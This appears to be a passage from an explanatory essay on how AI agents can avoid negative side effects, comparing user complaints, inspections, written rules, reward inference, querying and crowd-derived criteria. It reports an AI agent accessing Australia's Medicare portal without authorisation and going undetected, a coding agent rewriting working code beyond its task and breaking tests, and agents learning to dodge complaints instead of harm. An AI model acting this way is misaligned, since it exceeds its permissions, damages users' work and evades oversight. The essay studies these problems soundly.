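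For side effects, complaints and inspections work best together. Suppose inspections show that one mark in ten leads to a complaint, and the system has learned a penalty of 0.5 per push from the complaints. Dividing by the report rate of 0.1 restores the full penalty of 5. But if the robot then learns to leave marks where only one in fifty leads to a complaint, the learned penalty there is 0.1, and dividing by the old report rate gives only 1. The developers have to inspect again after every update, because training can change the report rate as well as the harm.

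## When user feedback can replace a written rule

Random inspections show developers how much harm users fail to report, but only after it has happened. An *explicit specification* is a rule, constraint or penalty that somebody writes down before the agent acts. It can prevent even the first case if somebody anticipates the harm in time. How well users' reports can replace such a rule depends mainly on five properties of the side effect: how often it happens, whether people can see it, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, and whether people agree about how bad it is.

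### One scratch, five properties

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by frequency, observability and reversibility, among other properties. In one of its examples, a robot sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall. Suppose this happens about once a week, at eye level, on ordinary paint, in the owner's living room. The owner notices a scratch, complains and touches up the paint, and the robot learns to keep its distance from walls. Feedback can replace a written rule here because the rule would have saved the owner little more than an hour of painting.

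The case for relying on feedback changes with each property of the scratch:

| Property | Feedback works well | A written rule works better |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a week | Once in 10,000 runs |
| Visibility | At eye level | Behind the sofa |
| Reversibility | On ordinary paint | On an old mural |
| Who bears it | The owner | The neighbours, in a shared stairwell |
| Agreement | People disagree about their own walls | People disagree about a wall they share |

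Frequency matters because nobody can complain about a scratch that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the robot has finished $n$ independent runs without a complaint, and each run has an unknown chance $h$ of scratching the wall. If people report every scratch, the chance of such a silence is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $h$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$h \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

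At a report rate of $r$, each run leads to a complaint with probability $hr$, so the bound rises to $3/(nr)$.

If users report every scratch, 3,000 runs without a report show that the robot probably scratches the wall in less than 0.1% of runs. The same runs show only that the scratch rate is probably below 1% if each scratch has a 10% chance of being reported. A robot that scratches the wall in 1% of runs would make about 30 scratches in 3,000 runs, and the chance that all 30 go unreported is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

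Having many users shortens the time needed to bound the harm rate. At a report rate of 0.1, bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 runs without a report. One robot that runs once a day would need more than 800 years, but 1,000 such robots would need only 300 days.

However, the bound applies to the average home. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a side effect can be rare overall but frequent in a small subset of cases. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a narrow hallway where the robot scratches the wall on one run in ten. The average rate is only 1 in 10,000 runs, but that household gets about 30 scratches in 300 daily runs.

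If the scratches are behind the sofa, where nobody looks, no number of runs without complaints lowers the bound. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the government's systems failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI learned of the access in August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

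A rule can prevent harm that users don't see by limiting something easier to measure. For example, it can require the robot to stay at least 10 centimetres from every wall, even if nobody ever moves the sofa to check the wall behind it.

Waiting for a report does more harm when the side effect can't be reversed. At a report rate of $r$, a side effect happens $1/r$ times on average, up to and including the first report. If the rate is 0.1, that means ten scratches, however rare scratches are. Ten scratches on ordinary paint take an afternoon to fix, though the robot may need a person to do it, but scratches on old murals are permanent. If the murals are in ten different homes, the company learns from the tenth, and the other nine owners get nothing in return for the damage.

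Even after an agent has learned a penalty, the penalty may not prevent severe harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it ranks the task above avoiding side effects. If an agent must never do something, it needs a constraint that takes priority over the task.

When the robot scratches the wall of a shared stairwell, the neighbours bear the damage but have no app for reporting it. A phone number printed on the robot would help. Otherwise, a written rule has to protect them, such as the shared minimum penalty.

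Disagreement among users can favour either feedback or a written rule. Suppose one owner repaints every spring and another spent a year restoring the panelling by hand. If each has their own walls, a single rule about wall damage will be too strict for one or too lenient for the other, and feedback lets the company suit both. If they share a hallway, more feedback will only confirm that they disagree. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining their preferences, which is itself an explicit specification.

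### Reading the written reward as evidence

Designers can also write a rule that the agent doesn't take literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, and rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it has no reason to go around the lava.

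Alice's reward does show what she wanted on lawns and paths, because she chose it with them in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they are thinking of:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the reward Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the one she meant, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind. $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and the expectation is over the trajectories a robot would follow in $\tilde{M}$ if it optimized $\tilde{w}$ as written. $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from $\tilde{w}$ which rewards she may have meant.

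For example, suppose the box-pushing robot's designer could have written a reward that ignores rugs or one that deducts 5 for each push over a rug, and chose the first. Before considering this choice, the robot assigns equal probability to the designer's true penalty being 0 or 5.

If the designer tested the robot in a room without a rug, both rewards would have produced the same 10-move trip. The designer's choice between them is then no evidence about whether rugs matter, and the probability that they do stays at 0.5. If the test room had a rug on the short route, the reward that ignores rugs would have produced a 10-move trip with three pushes over the rug, while the reward that penalises them would have produced the 14-move detour. A designer who minded the dirt would probably have noticed, so with $\beta = 0.2$ the probability that rugs matter falls to about 0.13.

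This changes the route. At a probability of 0.5, the direct route has an expected penalty of 7.5 in addition to its 10 moves, so the 14-move detour is better. At 0.13, the expected penalty is only 1.9, so the robot crosses the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan more cautiously and have the robot avoid places where its reward estimate is very uncertain.

In Lavaland, their simulated test world, this approach did better than following the written reward literally. In the harder versions, the designer had not built a lava detector, but the robot could still avoid lava by reasoning from raw sensor readings. This is an advantage over the feedback methods, which can't learn about the floor unless someone gives them a feature for it. But the robot has to know which environments its designer had in mind, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method doesn't scale to large, complex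 settings.

The method also can't distinguish dangerous new things from harmless ones. A robot that has never seen linoleum may avoid it as carefully as lava. It can detect that its designer never considered linoleum, but it has to ask the owner whether crossing it is acceptable.

### Asking only about the rules that matter

Few owners would answer forty questions before their robot started work. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, shows how an agent can decide which questions are worth asking. The agent sorts the features of its environment into those it may change (free), those it must not change (locked), and those it treats as locked until the user gives permission (unknown).

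In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the fastest route crosses a carpet. The robot could instead move one of two boxes and open a door, or go around the boxes and open the same door. It makes sense for the robot to ask the user about the carpet, the door and these two boxes. The building also contains a third box and another door, but the robot's best plan would leave them alone whatever the user said, so asking about them would waste the user's time.

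The user may still not want to answer every relevant question. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the robot ask one question about a limited number of features, and it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. Maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by asking that question instead of another of the same size.

Suppose the robot already has a safe route of 20 moves and could shorten it with permission:

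| What the robot changes | Moves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Opens a door | 15 |
| Opens the door and moves a chair | 12 |
| Dirties the rug | 10 |

If the agent asks only about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is locked and the door is free, and asking about the door would have saved 5 moves. If it asks only about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the rug is free, and asking about the rug would have saved 10 moves. It should therefore ask about the rug, which has a maximum regret of 5 moves. If it can ask about two features, it should choose the rug and the door, which lowers the maximum regret to 3 moves.

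This method needs a safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent doesn't have one, because every plan changes something the agent is unsure about. The agent asks one question at a time until it has found a safe plan or shown that none exists.

In one of their examples, both routes to a room go through a closed door. One route also crosses a rug, and the other requires moving a plant. The probability that the owner will allow the robot to open the door is 0.5, and the probability is 0.6 each for dirtying the rug and moving the plant. Asking about the rug first takes 2.24 questions on average, although it may seem the natural place to start because the owner is more likely to say yes.

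Asking about the door first takes only 1.7 questions on average. Half the time the owner says no, and one question is enough to show that the robot has no safe plan. Otherwise the robot asks about the rug, and in 40% of those cases it also has to ask about the plant, which gives $1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues found that quick approximations needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Calculating the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. But they assumed that a single user understands every question and always answers correctly, and they left cases with several users to future work. If Omar says the robot may dirty the rug and Vera says it may not, the method doesn't determine whose answer counts.

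This approach is safe because it is strict, but it can be too strict to be useful. If a rug runs from wall to wall and the owner would rather keep it clean, the robot won't deliver the box, even though the owner might have accepted a little dirt near the edge. With a learned penalty and some slack, the robot can find that kind of compromise.

### Letting a crowd write the criteria

Many people's judgements can also produce a written standard that applies to situations none of them saw. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, did this for agents that need to clean up damage they have caused on a computer. For example, an agent that posted a spreadsheet of employees' details in a public channel could just delete the message, or it could also check who still has access and tell the people affected.

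The researchers used a language model to generate 775 descriptions of such incidents and several recovery plans for each. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. From the 40 responses, the researchers drew up a list of eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it focuses on the problem
- how likely it is to work
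- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it communicates
- how far it respects the user's choices

Next, 230 people rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair, producing 1,130 comparisons. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. The weight they gave each criterion varied with the situation. They cared more about communication and the user's choices in incidents involving mental health support, and more about speed when the agent was directing city traffic.

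Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs and agreed only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans in each pair were equally popular overall, the two people picked the same plan about 57.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences in values. They may be partly right, but random clicking would also produce a low kappa, and only repeated questions could distinguish these explanations.

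They then tested whether the judgements could improve an agent. Their benchmark contains 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop computer, with a limit of either 15 or 50 steps. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans for each task. In one version, another language model picked a plan by applying the eight written criteria. In the other, a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons picked the plan. Human judges compared the results with those of an agent that had no such help:

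| How the agent chose its plan | Rating gain over the unaided agent | Estimated chance that judges prefer it to the unaided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | 75 points | 61% |
| Model trained on the comparisons | 120 points | 67% |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The written criteria achieved more than half the gain of the trained model, although they don't specify how much weight each criterion should get in each situation. The trained model could learn this from the comparisons, which may explain its better result. But the two versions used different models to judge the plans, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what was lost by writing the criteria down.

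People can read a list of eight criteria and object to it, an advantage that the ratings don't measure. Someone who thinks that speed should never outweigh informing the people affected can add that to the list without collecting another thousand comparisons.

However, the agent can apply such criteria only after the harm is detected. Li and colleagues assume a perfect detector for this, and they acknowledge that some damage cannot be repaired.

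People can also draft rules together. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites Collective Constitutional AI as a method for training models on the values of a chosen population. In the paper's own study, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion, by having an AI agent speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion.

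In a separate set of 5,947 simulated discussions, the agents gained more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Drafting rules through such agents would therefore give more power to people who know how to instruct them, much as learning from complaints gives more power to people who complain often.

### When the rule is out of date

A written rule can itself cause side effects if the world changes and nobody updates the rule. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this with the files developers use to give coding agents a project's conventions. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print commands for showing messages, although the project had since moved to a logging system.

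They then had two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. Each agent worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in all. In one condition, the user's settings contained an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code where it differed from the documentation, and to report any conflicts.

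| Outcome | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs. In the 20 runs where it rewrote working code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The projects' original tests failed afterwards in 17 of those runs. The user had asked only for a new feature, so the rewriting was a side effect caused by the written rule.

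Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives an outdated description of the code in the instruction file more authority than the code itself.

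The extra sentence worked well, but it was another written rule. Xu and Wu tested it only in projects where the code was right and the file was wrong. If a team had just banned an unsafe practice that its old code still contained, the sentence might lead an agent to copy that practice.

Outdated instruction files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a count of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of such files had not changed since they were first saved. Not all of those files are wrong, but in another count, 23% of 356 public projects had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

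They suggest distinguishing rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you save your changes" is a rule, and it still makes sense after the code changes. "We show messages with print" describes the code, so an agent can check whether it is still true. The same distinction helps in a home. If Vera moves to a quieter bedroom, "don't wake Vera" is still a good rule, but "cleaning the hall at night wakes Vera" may no longer be true.

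Feedback can help keep such rules current. Users who read Claude Code's 79 reports of a conflict had the information they needed to correct the file. A household robot could similarly tell its owner that it avoids the hall at night because of a rule from last year, and ask whether the reason for the rule still applies.

### The best case for each

The best argument for written rules is that feedback usually requires somebody to suffer the harm first, and the company may never hear from people who don't use the robot. An agent can also lower a penalty based on complaints by learning to avoid the complaints. It can't lower a penalty that its designers fixed in advance, though it may still find a way around the rule's wording.

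The best argument for feedback is that people can write rules only about harms they have thought of. Alice left out a penalty for lava because she was building a robot for lawns, not because she was careless. A longer list of rules would cover more cases, but more of them could become outdated, and somebody would have to keep checking them. Users react to what the agent is doing now, in homes and projects that its designers have never seen.

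These arguments mostly concern different harms, so designers can accept both. They should write a rule against any severe harm they can name in advance. They can leave mild, visible and repairable harms to feedback, even ones they could have named, as long as the people affected can report them.

Neither approach deals well with a severe harm that nobody has thought of. The agent's safest option is probably to avoid unfamiliar things or ask before touching them. This caution means slower work and more questions for the owner, and it protects the mural only if the robot detects that the mural isn't ordinary paint.
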